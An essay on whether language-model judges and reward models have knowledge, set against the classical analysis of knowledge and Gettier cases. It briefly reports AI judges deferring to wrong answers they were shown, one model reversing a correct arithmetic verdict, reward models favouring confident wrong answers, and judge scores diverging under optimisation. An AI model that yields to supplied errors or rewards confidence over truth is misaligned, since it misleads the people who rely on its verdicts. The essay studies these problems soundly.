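# Whether language models that judge outputs have knowledge

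## Language models as judges and the classical analysis of knowledge

A language model is a neural network that computes how a piece of text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and since about 2023 developers have also used these models as judges. They give the model a question and an answer, usually one that another model wrote, and ask how good the answer is. Engineers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The judge's verdict may be a grade, a word such as "correct", or a choice between two answers.

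Whether a language model judge knows anything about the answers it grades is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. The question also matters in practice, because a grader who knows the subject and one who merely rewards long, confident answers can give the same marks until a long, confident answer is wrong.

### From predicting tokens to returning a verdict

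A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the example "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. To generate text, whether a sonnet or a grade, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the lengthened text.

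The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model on a huge collection of text, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. In posttraining, developers train it further, first on prompts paired with good responses and then on responses that people have ranked. Machine-learning researchers call the information stored in the weights "parametric knowledge", as opposed to information in the prompt. Using the term doesn't commit them to the view that storing information this way amounts to knowing it.

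The argument that a language model knows nothing because developers built it to predict tokens commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Posttraining optimises the model for things other than prediction, and the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. Rejecting this argument does not show that language models have knowledge.

A suitable prompt is enough to make a model a judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the procedure as E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C), where x is the thing to assess, C is the context (mostly instructions), ⊕ joins the two into one text, and E is the evaluation the model generates. The judge can even be the same model that wrote the answer, given a different prompt.

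*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the practice standard and is the source of the usual prompts. In single-answer grading, the prompt contains a question and one answer, which the judge rates from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. Gu and colleagues add yes-or-no questions, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. Any of these prompts can also include a correct answer for reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including one for factual tasks on which the judge "may not have reliable knowledge", which seems to presuppose that the judge does have reliable knowledge on other tasks.

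Prompts also differ in how much they have the judge write before its verdict. The model generates each token from all the earlier ones, so any reasoning it writes first becomes part of the input to its verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, which asks only for a short explanation, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer, which GPT-4 had generated in a separate run without the two candidates in the prompt. Twenty trials on a 2023 model can't establish how often judges err today, but they show that the same weights can return different verdicts on the same answers when the prompt changes. This makes it hard to say without qualification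 that the judge knew, or did not know, which answers were right.

Some judges write nothing at all. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, ran the model once per item, read off the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5 at the point where the rating would appear, and took their weighted average, Σ r·P(r). If a model puts 0.7 on 5, 0.2 on 4 and 0.1 on 3, the rating is 4.6, a number the model never produced as text. For yes-or-no verdicts Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compute the share that goes to yes:

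p(YES) = q(YES) / (q(YES) + q(NO)),

where q is the probability the model gives to the tokens that express each verdict. Written reasoning tends to narrow the gap between the two ways of reading a verdict. After it, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the probabilities often bunch so tightly that the average lies close to the single most likely score. Without it the two can differ, and then anyone who asks what the judge "takes to be true" has to say whether they mean the printed token or the probabilities behind it.

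Developers evaluate models by averaging verdicts over many questions into a score or a win rate. They also use verdicts in training as a reward signal, the number that makes similar outputs more or less likely in future. In the scheme that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge answers True or False on one criterion, and an answer of True produces a fixed reward. Where nobody can check quality directly, the reward comes from a judge or from a reward model, a network trained on comparisons to return a single score.

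Developers often train the judges as well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores from 0 to 9 that a large model, gpt-oss-120b, had given to a set of answers. For judges that reason before scoring, the training included a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s is the large model's score and ŝ is the small judge's. A judge that gives 6 where the large model gave 9 earns 0.89. The formula accounts for the quality of the answer only through the large model's score.

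### Knowledge as justified true belief

Most philosophical work on knowledge concerns propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) gives the example of Susan, who knows that Alyssa is a musician. Knowing Alyssa herself, or knowing Vancouver, is a different kind of knowledge called acquaintance. Knowing how to ride a bicycle seems to be a third kind, though philosophers dispute whether it is separate.

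On the classical analysis of knowledge, a subject S knows a proposition P if and only if three conditions hold.

1. P is true. Nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. People do say they "knew" the home team would lose when it then won, but most philosophers treat that as exaggeration.
2. S believes that P. A truth that S has never accepted is not something S knows. The belief has to be outright, closer to having settled the question than to thinking P fairly likely.
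3. S is justified in believing that P. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and turns out to be right, has a true belief and still did not know. The condition is there to exclude lucky guesses.

A belief is justified in this sense if it has adequate support, even if S has never defended it. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, though they would struggle to defend the claim.

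Some philosophers have questioned whether knowledge requires belief. In 1966, Colin Radford described a man named Albert who answers history quiz questions correctly, including the year Queen Elizabeth died, while thinking he is only guessing. Albert gets so many answers right that he must once have learned them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that he has a tacit belief, or that he does not know. A language model that returns correct verdicts with no clear sign of conviction resembles Albert, at least on the surface.

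Some philosophers also recognise a weaker, everyday sense of "know", a lightweight sense that requires only true belief. A teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want to know how many will write "Vienna", regardless of how they came to believe it. Most of these philosophers agree that there is also a stronger sense, which requires justification or something like it.

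The three conditions are not enough for knowledge in the stronger sense. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed this with two invented cases. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. He does not know that he himself will get the job, or that he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and his evidence was about Jones's.

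Nearly all epistemologists accept that cases of this kind show the classical analysis to be incomplete, though most still hold that each of its three conditions is necessary. Some have tried to repair the analysis by adding a condition that rules out luck. Others have adopted reliabilism, which replaces justification with the requirement that a reliable process produced the belief. No proposal has won general acceptance, so there is no agreed definition to apply to a language model, and anyone who says that a judge does or does not know something should explain what they mean by "know".

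### The Canberra example

Suppose that someone asks for the capital of Australia. One answer says Canberra and another says Sydney. A judge receives the question and both answers, without a reference answer, and prefers Canberra. "Prefers" describes the verdict and nothing more; whether there is a belief behind it is part of what needs settling. The verdict is right, and there are at least four different things the judge might be said to know:

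- that Canberra is the capital of Australia;
- that the first answer is correct;
- that people would prefer the first answer;
- how to grade answers to such questions.

A language model can answer a question correctly and still misjudge other answers to it, which we would not expect of a competent geography teacher. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 was asked for the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Asked on its own, it correctly answered $280. When it judged two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it calculated the subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but gave their sum as $295 and declared the second answer correct. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the supplied answers misled it. Similarly, a model could name Canberra when asked for Australia's capital and yet, as a judge, approve Sydney.

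The opposite mismatch is also possible. If the prompt includes the reference answer "Canberra", a judge could return the right verdict by matching words, even with no information about Australia in its weights. Perhaps it would then learn the fact from the reference, as a reader learns it from an atlas, but the matching would succeed whether or not it did.

The answer people would prefer may not be correct. Sydney is bigger and more famous than Australia's capital, and a group of people who took it for the capital would choose the wrong answer. The claim that a judge knows what people would prefer is also indefinite until someone specifies which people. Narayanan compared the ratings of one judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, with two sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries. On a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, the judge's ratings correlated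 between 0.43 and 0.61 with those of three experts, depending on the quality rated, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since they agreed well with one another. The two groups followed different procedures (the experts saw each other's first scores before rating again), so the gap may not come from expertise, and the result does not show that either group was right.

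Knowing how to grade covers a range of cases, so a single verdict is poor evidence of it. An elementary part of the skill is giving the same verdict when two answers swap positions. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of very similar answers, which made the test hard. GPT-4 was consistent in 65 per cent of cases and Claude-v1 in 24 per cent. A judge that applies a marking scheme well might have much of the skill but know few of the facts. The bookshop verdict suggests that the reverse also happens.

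A judge could reach the correct verdict on Canberra whether it knows all four of these things or none of them, since a coin toss would pick Canberra half the time. Gulati and Wunder face a similar problem when they train a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activity, to predict which answers are correct. Whether an answer is correct usually matches whether the judge takes it to be correct, so they cannot tell which of the two the probe is detecting. Cases where the candidates diverge, such as the bookshop case, are therefore better evidence than any number of verdicts like the one on Canberra.

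A judge sees both answers and picks Canberra as the better one. It might know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, that the first answer is correct, that people would prefer that answer, or how to grade such answers. Which of these, if any, does it know, and on what account of knowledge?

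## Learned reward functions and what a score says

A judge comparing two answers to a question about Australia's capital returns a verdict such as "the first answer is better". A reward model returns a number for each answer, perhaps 2.0 for Canberra and 0.5 for Sydney. Developers use both to supply the reward signal in training, and some researchers, including Liu and colleagues, call both "judges". Someone might therefore argue that a judge is just another reward function, and that something that hands out numbers knows nothing. Whether this argument works depends partly on what the numbers mean, which depends on where they come from.

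### Fitting scores to comparisons

Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people to pick the better one in each pair. They then take a language model, replace the part that returns token probabilities with one that returns a single number, and train it to score the chosen responses above the rejected ones. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

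P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 differ by 1.5, and 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that raters will choose Canberra over Sydney 82 per cent of the time. In training, each comparison carries a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the choice the rater actually made. If the rater picked Canberra, the penalty is 0.20. If the rater picked Sydney it is 1.70, and training shifts the weights to shrink the gap between the scores.

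Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability at 0.82, because 102.0 and 100.5 still differ by 1.5. Comparison data therefore cannot determine where the zero should be. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that statisticians instead set it by convention, for example by requiring the scores to add up to zero.

The formula suits things that are compared many times, such as sports teams. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard that had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A response in a reward model's training data typically appears in one comparison, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared with anything. It can score these only by using features they share with the training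 responses, and it gets those features from the language model it was built from.

Sun and colleagues also explain that the formula assumes every response has a definite underlying value, each rater compares the two values after adding their own biases, and the differences between those biases follow a fixed bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Some patterns of choice contradict these assumptions. If 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C, the formula requires 84 per cent to prefer A to C. If they instead split evenly between A and C, no scores can reproduce all three results. In general, according to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), scores can reproduce the choices exactly only if their log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

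A mistake that most raters share causes no such trouble. Suppose 70 per cent of them prefer a confident "Sydney" to a hesitant "Canberra, I think". A score difference of log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, in Sydney's favour reproduces this preference. More raters of the same kind would only confirm it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* makes the same point about habits such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley-Terry scores can represent these habits perfectly and still rank answers in the reverse of the order raters would reach on reflection.

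Raters seem to mark down hesitant answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against hedged wording in both human preference data and reward models, though the human data showed no matching preference for emphatic wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached random confidence scores to responses. Reward models gave higher scores to responses with higher confidence numbers, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including leading ones, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five tended to score a blunt wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

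### What a score could be true of

A score of 2.0, taken alone, is not what philosophers call truth-apt, because it can't be true or false. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes count a numerical statement as meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible change of scale. If it was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and is 110 today, the ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but about 1.15 in Celsius, so "1.10 times as hot" is not meaningful in this sense. Ratios of reward scores have the same problem. Canberra's 2.0 is four times Sydney's 0.5, but after adding 100 to both, the ratio is barely above one.

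The difference of 1.5 stays the same after the change of scale, and it implies that about 82 per cent of raters like these would prefer this answer to that one. That claim can be true or false, and asking more raters would test it. But it is a claim about raters. If 70 per cent of them prefer "Sydney", a reward model that puts Sydney 0.85 ahead is right about their preferences, but its scores don't establish which city is the capital. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this point when he called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a post quoted by Willison (2024).

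Developers who only want to pick the best response need even less. Sun and colleagues point out that any transformation of the scores that keeps their order is enough for this. The 82 per cent then no longer matters either, and only the ranking can be right or wrong.

It seems correct that the developer, not the reward model, expresses these propositions, by using the formula to interpret the difference. But a score can still be accurate or inaccurate about something, just as a thermometer can be off by two degrees without making a claim about the weather. We can therefore ask what the score is accurate or inaccurate about without first deciding whether the reward model makes claims.

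A reward model's score need not measure what people prefer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models for mathematics whose training data label each solution correct or incorrect. Developers read such a model's score as the probability that the solution is correct, given the question, which is much closer to what we want a judge to know. To find out what the scores depended on, Xu and colleagues removed or altered parts of the input. Deleting the question changed the scores least. When they used one reward model to pick the best of 16 candidate solutions, its picks were correct 66.5 per cent of the time with the question and 66.1 per cent without it, on average across four sets of problems.

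They conclude that these models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent. That may be slightly overstated. A written solution often reveals most of the question, and choosing answers with the reward model improved only modestly on the answering model's 64.4 per cent without selection, so there was little improvement to lose when the question was removed. Changing the numbers in the question also disturbed the scores more than deleting it did, which suggests that the reward model compares the question with the solution when it has both. Still, the developer may intend the score as the probability that an answer is correct while it mostly tracks coherence, and a solution can be coherent but wrong because it solves a different problem.

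### The role of supplying reward and the state of knowing

A person, a program, a reward model or a judge can supply reward, whether or not it knows that the answer is correct.

Searle argues in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* that when a baseball umpire calls a runner out, the umpire both makes a factual claim and issues a ruling. If nobody tagged the runner, the claim is false, but the runner is still out for the purposes of the game. The ruling stands whether the umpire saw the tag or guessed. A reward works like the ruling, because training makes the rewarded answer more likely whether or not it is correct.

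A language model can be useful as a reward model, meaning that its written verdicts serve as the reward, while knowing at best rather little about which answers are right. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on difficult mathematics problems and used the same model to judge its answers. The trained model's average score on five sets of competition problems rose from 35.2 to 38.8 per cent. Yet on a separate set of correct and incorrect answers, the judge's verdicts matched the labels only 56.6 per cent of the time, and random guessing would get 50 per cent on an evenly split set. Presumably a small advantage over chance adds up over thousands of verdicts when the errors do not all favour the same kind of answer.

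The same model can also judge better when it has more information. Whitehouse and colleagues found that a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, judged answers 16 per cent more accurately when the prompt included the reference answer. A single judge might also recognise Canberra as the correct answer to one question and guess on the next, and the reward would be the same for both.

The argument from the beginning of the section fails because it uses "reward function" in two senses. It says that a reward function only assigns numbers, that developers use judges as reward functions, and that a judge therefore knows nothing. The first premise is true of a function in the mathematical sense, which is a pairing of outputs with numbers and has no knowledge. The second premise is about the system that produces the pairing, and that system may have knowledge, just as an examiner who draws up a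 list of marks may know a great deal of chemistry. The conclusion would follow only if any system that developers use as a reward function could do nothing except assign numbers. That is false of the judges in *RLLM*, which write out their reasoning before they score. Training uses only the score, but the reasoning still took place. The mistake resembles the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner identified.

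A system can serve as a judge with little or no knowledge, so success at judging is poor evidence of knowledge. Strong optimisation against a judge can even make its scores diverge from real quality.

A scalar reward model returns only a number, but that does not show that it lacks knowledge, since a person who could communicate only by moving a slider would still know things. Whether the model has knowledge depends on what produces the number, and rater choices are only part of that. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, starting from different language models. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants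 of "Freedom" highest. In the researchers' own training runs, which used identical data and settings for both families, the gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based models narrowed early and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to make the gap small.

A scalar score therefore reflects influences from pretraining that no rater introduced. These influences may not be knowledge. "Love" is not a more correct answer than "Freedom", so what these reward models inherited looks more like a preference than knowledge of a fact.

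### Four ways to produce a reward

The systems developers use differ in what they can do besides produce a reward, and some of those differences affect whether we would say the systems know anything.

| System | What it returns | Explanation | New questions | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the answer | Match or no match with a reference answer | The rule, which anyone can read in the code | Only where a reference answer exists in a form the program can parse | When a programmer changes the code |
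| Scalar reward model | One number per response | None | Any text, with success that depends heavily on the underlying language model | Through further training |
| Model trained to write a judgement before scoring | Reasons, then a score or a choice | Written reasons, which may or may not have produced the score | Any text, though skill at judging one model's answers may not carry over to another's | While it writes, or through a new prompt or more training |
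| General model with a judging prompt | Whatever the prompt asks for | Written reasons on request, with the same doubt | Any text, and any criteria that fit in the prompt | Through a new prompt or an objection, but only for that exchange |

The checking program is the most dependable of the four within its range, but that range is narrow, and nobody would say that the program knows the capital of Australia. Whitehouse and colleagues used a checking program to train their small model on problems with easily checked answers, and the model's competition average rose from 35.2 to 39.6 per cent. When they trained it on problems whose answers are complicated mathematical objects, which checking programs often fail to recognise as equal, the average reached only 35.7 per cent.

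Scalar reward models accept any text, but *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that they do not explain why one response is better. This does not rule out knowledge on the classical analysis, but it removes one ordinary way of finding out whether someone knows something. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows theoretically that if training leaves the language model's internal representations fixed and adjusts only the part that returns the score, those representations largely determine how well the reward model handles new questions.

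Writing a judgement first seems to help. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the same small model on the harder problems without reference answers, its competition average reached 36.1 per cent with the best of three scalar reward models, 41.9 with a general 32-billion-parameter model given a judging prompt, and 43.4 with that larger model after training as a judge. Size explains part of the difference, since the scalar models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the 1.7-billion-parameter judge also beat all three of them, at 38.8. Written reasons are evidently not enough on their own, though, because a prompted Llama judge with 8 billion parameters reached 35.7, clearly beating one scalar model but falling just short of the other two.

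A judge that can revise its verdict in response to a good objection can also be misled by a bad one. GPT-4, for example, added up a bookshop bill incorrectly because it had been shown wrong totals. A scalar reward model can only treat an objection as more text to score.

### Whether training adds knowledge or brings it out

Training usually makes a judge more accurate, at least by the standard used to label its training data. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers, and its agreement with the much larger gpt-oss-120b rose from 79.8 to 90.0 per cent. When the model reasoned before choosing, training raised agreement from 85.0 to 94.8 per cent. These figures don't measure how often gpt-oss-120b was right, so some of what the smaller judge learned may be the larger one's preferences. Liu and colleagues also gave an untrained 14-billion-parameter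 judge marking criteria that the larger model had written for each question. Agreement rose from 0.42 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the judge had been falling short partly because it lacked the standard it was supposed to apply.

Developers can make a model a much more accurate judge without changing its weights. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports that adding written criteria to the prompt and combining several verdicts from the same model raised accuracy on a standard test of judges by 13.5 percentage points, to 85.8 per cent. The criteria give the model some information, but repeating the question adds none, so any gain from combining verdicts must come from an ability the model already had.

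Whitehouse and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. The same training raised accuracy from 70.3 to 81.1 per cent in their 32-billion-parameter judge, but only from 56.6 to 56.9 per cent in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The reward was 1 if the judge's score matched the label and 0 otherwise, so it showed whether the judge was wrong but not why. The small model needed mathematical knowledge just as much, so it should also have improved if the training supplied that knowledge. The natural reading is that the larger model already had most of what it needed and the small one had little for training to bring out. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn more from the same feedback.

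Studies of hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally before producing its output, support the idea that much of the information is there beforehand. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a simple formula that computes a reward from a language model's hidden states. The formula outperformed ordinary reward models while using fewer than 0.005 per cent of their parameters. A formula that small can hardly contain the ability to recognise a good answer, so it was probably using a distinction already present in the hidden states. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) also found usable reward signals in the hidden states of general language models. However, the model may not use the information that a researcher can extract, and neither result shows that the model would have given the right verdict if asked.

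*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a judge for philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, fields where, unlike in mathematics, often nobody can check the answer. The researchers used expert ratings of critiques of arguments to train Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, to return a single digit from 0 to 9 with no written reasoning. The training target was a small bell curve around the expert's rating, so that a near miss was penalized less than a large one. Training on a few hundred rated critiques closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from Anthropic. In one of the five ways they divided the data, the error in ranking critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and much longer training reduced it to 0.053.

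Most of the improvement was on bad critiques, especially those written by language models. In one test set, the untrained judge scored 29 per cent of the worthless model-written critiques at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 10 per cent of the worthless human-written ones. After training, it scored none of either kind that high. To check whether the judge had only learned to distrust fluent machine prose, the researchers had the critiques rewritten, and the improvement held. On Mandarin translations, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions, but longer training nearly halved the error there as well. The post concedes that some superficial cue could survive the rewording.

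The paper concludes that models are "under-elicited" on this kind of reasoning, meaning they can do more than they show by default. This is mostly convincing, since a few hundred digits could not have taught the models philosophy.

The ratings came with few comments, so most of what the trained judge uses to tell a strong critique from a weak one must have been in the model before training. Training could still have added something smaller, such as how good a critique had to be for the experts to rate it highly, or the fact that polished critiques are often empty.

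If that is right, the untrained judge is a strange case for the classical analysis. Radford's Albert lacks conviction but gives the right dates. The untrained judge apparently had the information it needed to recognize a worthless critique, yet scored it at 0.9 or more. That information may have been in its weights, but it is hard to say that the judge knew the critique was bad when it rated the critique excellent.

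## Simulation: whose verdict the judge gives

The untrained philosophy judge may have overrated worthless critiques because it was producing the rating a generous reviewer would give. Language models learn to predict text written by all kinds of people, including careless graders. If a judge imitates a careless grader, its verdict may be better evidence about that kind of grader than about what the model could work out.

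### The model and the characters it produces

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus calls a trained language model a simulator and the characters that appear in its text simulacra. The model relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to people. A student's failure on an exam isn't a failure of the laws of physics, since another student who obeys the same laws may pass. Likewise, one prompt can lead a model to produce a character who fails a test, and another can lead it to produce a character who passes.

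janus rightly warns against concluding from this comparison that only a language model's characters know things, as only the students do. A model's weights can contain information about the capital of Australia, which the laws of physics do not, and every character the model produces draws on the same weights.

janus points out that training a model to predict text also favours realism over correctness. A model that only produced true statements would be bad at predicting fiction or celebrities' posts. Similarly, if a collection of marked homework includes the teachers' mistakes, the best prediction of the next mark will sometimes be an incorrect mark.

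Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, similarly describe chatbots as playing characters. They imagine a chatbot that was trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and names France as the current champions. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken, but Shanahan and colleagues deny that the chatbot literally believes it. They think its character wants to tell the truth and believes what a well-informed person believed in 2018. On their account, a judge that marked "Argentina" wrong would likewise be playing an honest grader with the same outdated beliefs.

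The chatbot need not have settled on a role in advance. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the player regenerates that message, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have picked one at the start. A judge that writes a page of comments before choosing between two answers may not have picked one at the start either.

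They also suggest regenerating replies to find out why a chatbot has said something false. If the replies vary widely, it is probably making things up. If it keeps repeating the same falsehood, it probably has wrong information in its weights or is playing a deceptive character, which asking the same question in a different context might reveal. Anyone can run this check on a judge, but it won't distinguish a model with wrong information from one that consistently plays a misinformed grader.

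### How training settles on one character

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have had only pretraining, and thought further training might blur the line between model and character. Nearly all judges in use have had further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this training mostly refines one character, the Assistant. They are wary of attributing beliefs to the network but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as a reader attributes beliefs to a character in a novel. On this view, a chatbot working as a judge normally gives the Assistant's verdict.

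Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three models. They had each model answer 240 questions in the role of each of 275 characters, such as a bard, a ghost and an examiner, and averaged its internal activity over the answers for each role. Then they found the dimension along which these averages differed most. Fantastical or theatrical characters lay at one end in all three models, and characters such as evaluators, examiners and analysts lay at the other. The default Assistant was only 3 per cent of the way in from the second end. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same dimensions in the one model they could also examine before post-training.

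A chatbot prompted to act as a grader is therefore playing something close to its default character. But Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to the Assistant only loosely. The models drifted away from it in emotional conversations and when users pressed them about their own workings, but stayed close to it in coding and other bounded tasks. Grading a geography answer is a bounded task, so drift is probably rare there. It may be more likely when the model grades a conversation with a distressed user.

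Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains, and one of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's traits also affect what the model writes for other characters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, not reply to it. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave each outcome about 50 per cent. Claude's predictions matched the Assistant's preferences even though the user was flipping the coin. If post-training changes what a model predicts for other speakers, the model and the Assistant are less separate than a novelist and a character.

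### From playing a knower to not knowing

The simulator view suggests an argument that judges do not know whether the answers they grade are correct:

1. A judge outputs what some grader would write.
2. Producing what a knower would write is not the same as knowing.
3. So the judge does not know that its verdict is correct.

The second premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. An actor who plays a physician need not be one, but some actors have medical degrees. The argument needs a stronger premise, that anything that produces a knower's words by imitation lacks the knower's knowledge. Whether that is plausible depends on what it takes to produce the words.

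A simulated chess master who beats strong opponents has to play good moves. The opponents are outside the simulation, and in a new position there is no earlier game to copy, so something in the system must work out which moves are good. A physician in a novel only has to convince the readers, because the novelist can decide that the patient recovers even if the diagnosis is nonsense. Marks and colleagues make the related point that a model in pretraining has to learn the rules of chess to predict how all sorts of chess games continue, and long multiplication to predict the worked solution of 347 × 28.

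Some verdicts resemble the chess moves. Suppose a judge marks answers to thousands of new multiplication problems and is nearly always right, accepting 9,716 for 347 × 28 and rejecting 9,616. It must calculate the product or check the answer in some equivalent way, because it could not be right so often just by sounding like a mathematics teacher. Other verdicts are more like the novel. If a judge calls an essay insightful, and developers only compare this verdict with the opinions of people who skimmed the essay, the judge may pass the test just by sounding like a perceptive critic.

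The simulated chess master has no memory or processor apart from the model's, so it is hard to credit the skill to the character and not to the model. janus holds that the model's own power limits how skilled its characters can be, and Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has at least the combined capacities of its characters. They deny that the simulator has beliefs, which would rule out knowledge on the classical analysis, but they can hardly deny that the model has the information or ability it needs to return the right verdict.

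It is much harder to infer from a wrong verdict that the model lacks the information, because a strong model can play a grader who makes mistakes, just as it can play a weak chess player. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The sentence is the same whether the author knows better and wants the character to be wrong or is wrong too.

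A judge also probably doesn't always output what some grader would write. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and called it correct. Hardly any human grader would write that. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was failing to combine two traits of the Assistant, a tendency to answer no to simple arithmetic questions and a knowledgeable character. That may be right, but if even this answer counts as what some grader would write, the first premise rules out very little.

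Judges with special training fit the premise even less well. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded their judges for matching a correct label, not for resembling a human grader. Marks and colleagues consider a version of the objection that such training only changes which writer the model imitates, and find it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### What an expert persona changes

If a judge's verdicts depend on the character it plays, asking it to play an expert should produce expert verdicts, provided the model has the expertise. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4. The model compared pairs of answers to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, as did ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, each group in its own field.

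Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the dietitians from 64 to 68 per cent, and with the psychologists from 60 to 64 per cent. The dietitians agreed with one another 75 per cent of the time and the psychologists 72 per cent, so the instruction closed about a third of a fairly small gap. With only 25 questions in each field, the improvement could be due to chance.

Szymanski and colleagues then put the same questions to laypeople. GPT-4 agreed with them 80 per cent of the time in both fields, and the expert persona lowered this to 76 per cent. If the persona changed the character, we would expect this move towards the specialists and away from laypeople. Results on narrower questions were more mixed. Agreement with the dietitians about which answer was more accurate rose from 56 to 67 per cent, but agreement with the psychologists about which was clearer fell from 70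 to 40 per cent.

The specialists' comments may explain some of this. They liked short, plain answers that would not overwhelm a client, while GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail. It also failed to object to advice that the specialists considered harmful. A persona cannot give a model knowledge of dietetics that it lacks, and it may prompt the model to imitate a popular idea of how experts talk. The small improvement could therefore mean that GPT-4 lacked the expertise, or that it had the expertise but played the expert badly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better on both counts.

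### Translating what the model has worked out or predicting the human

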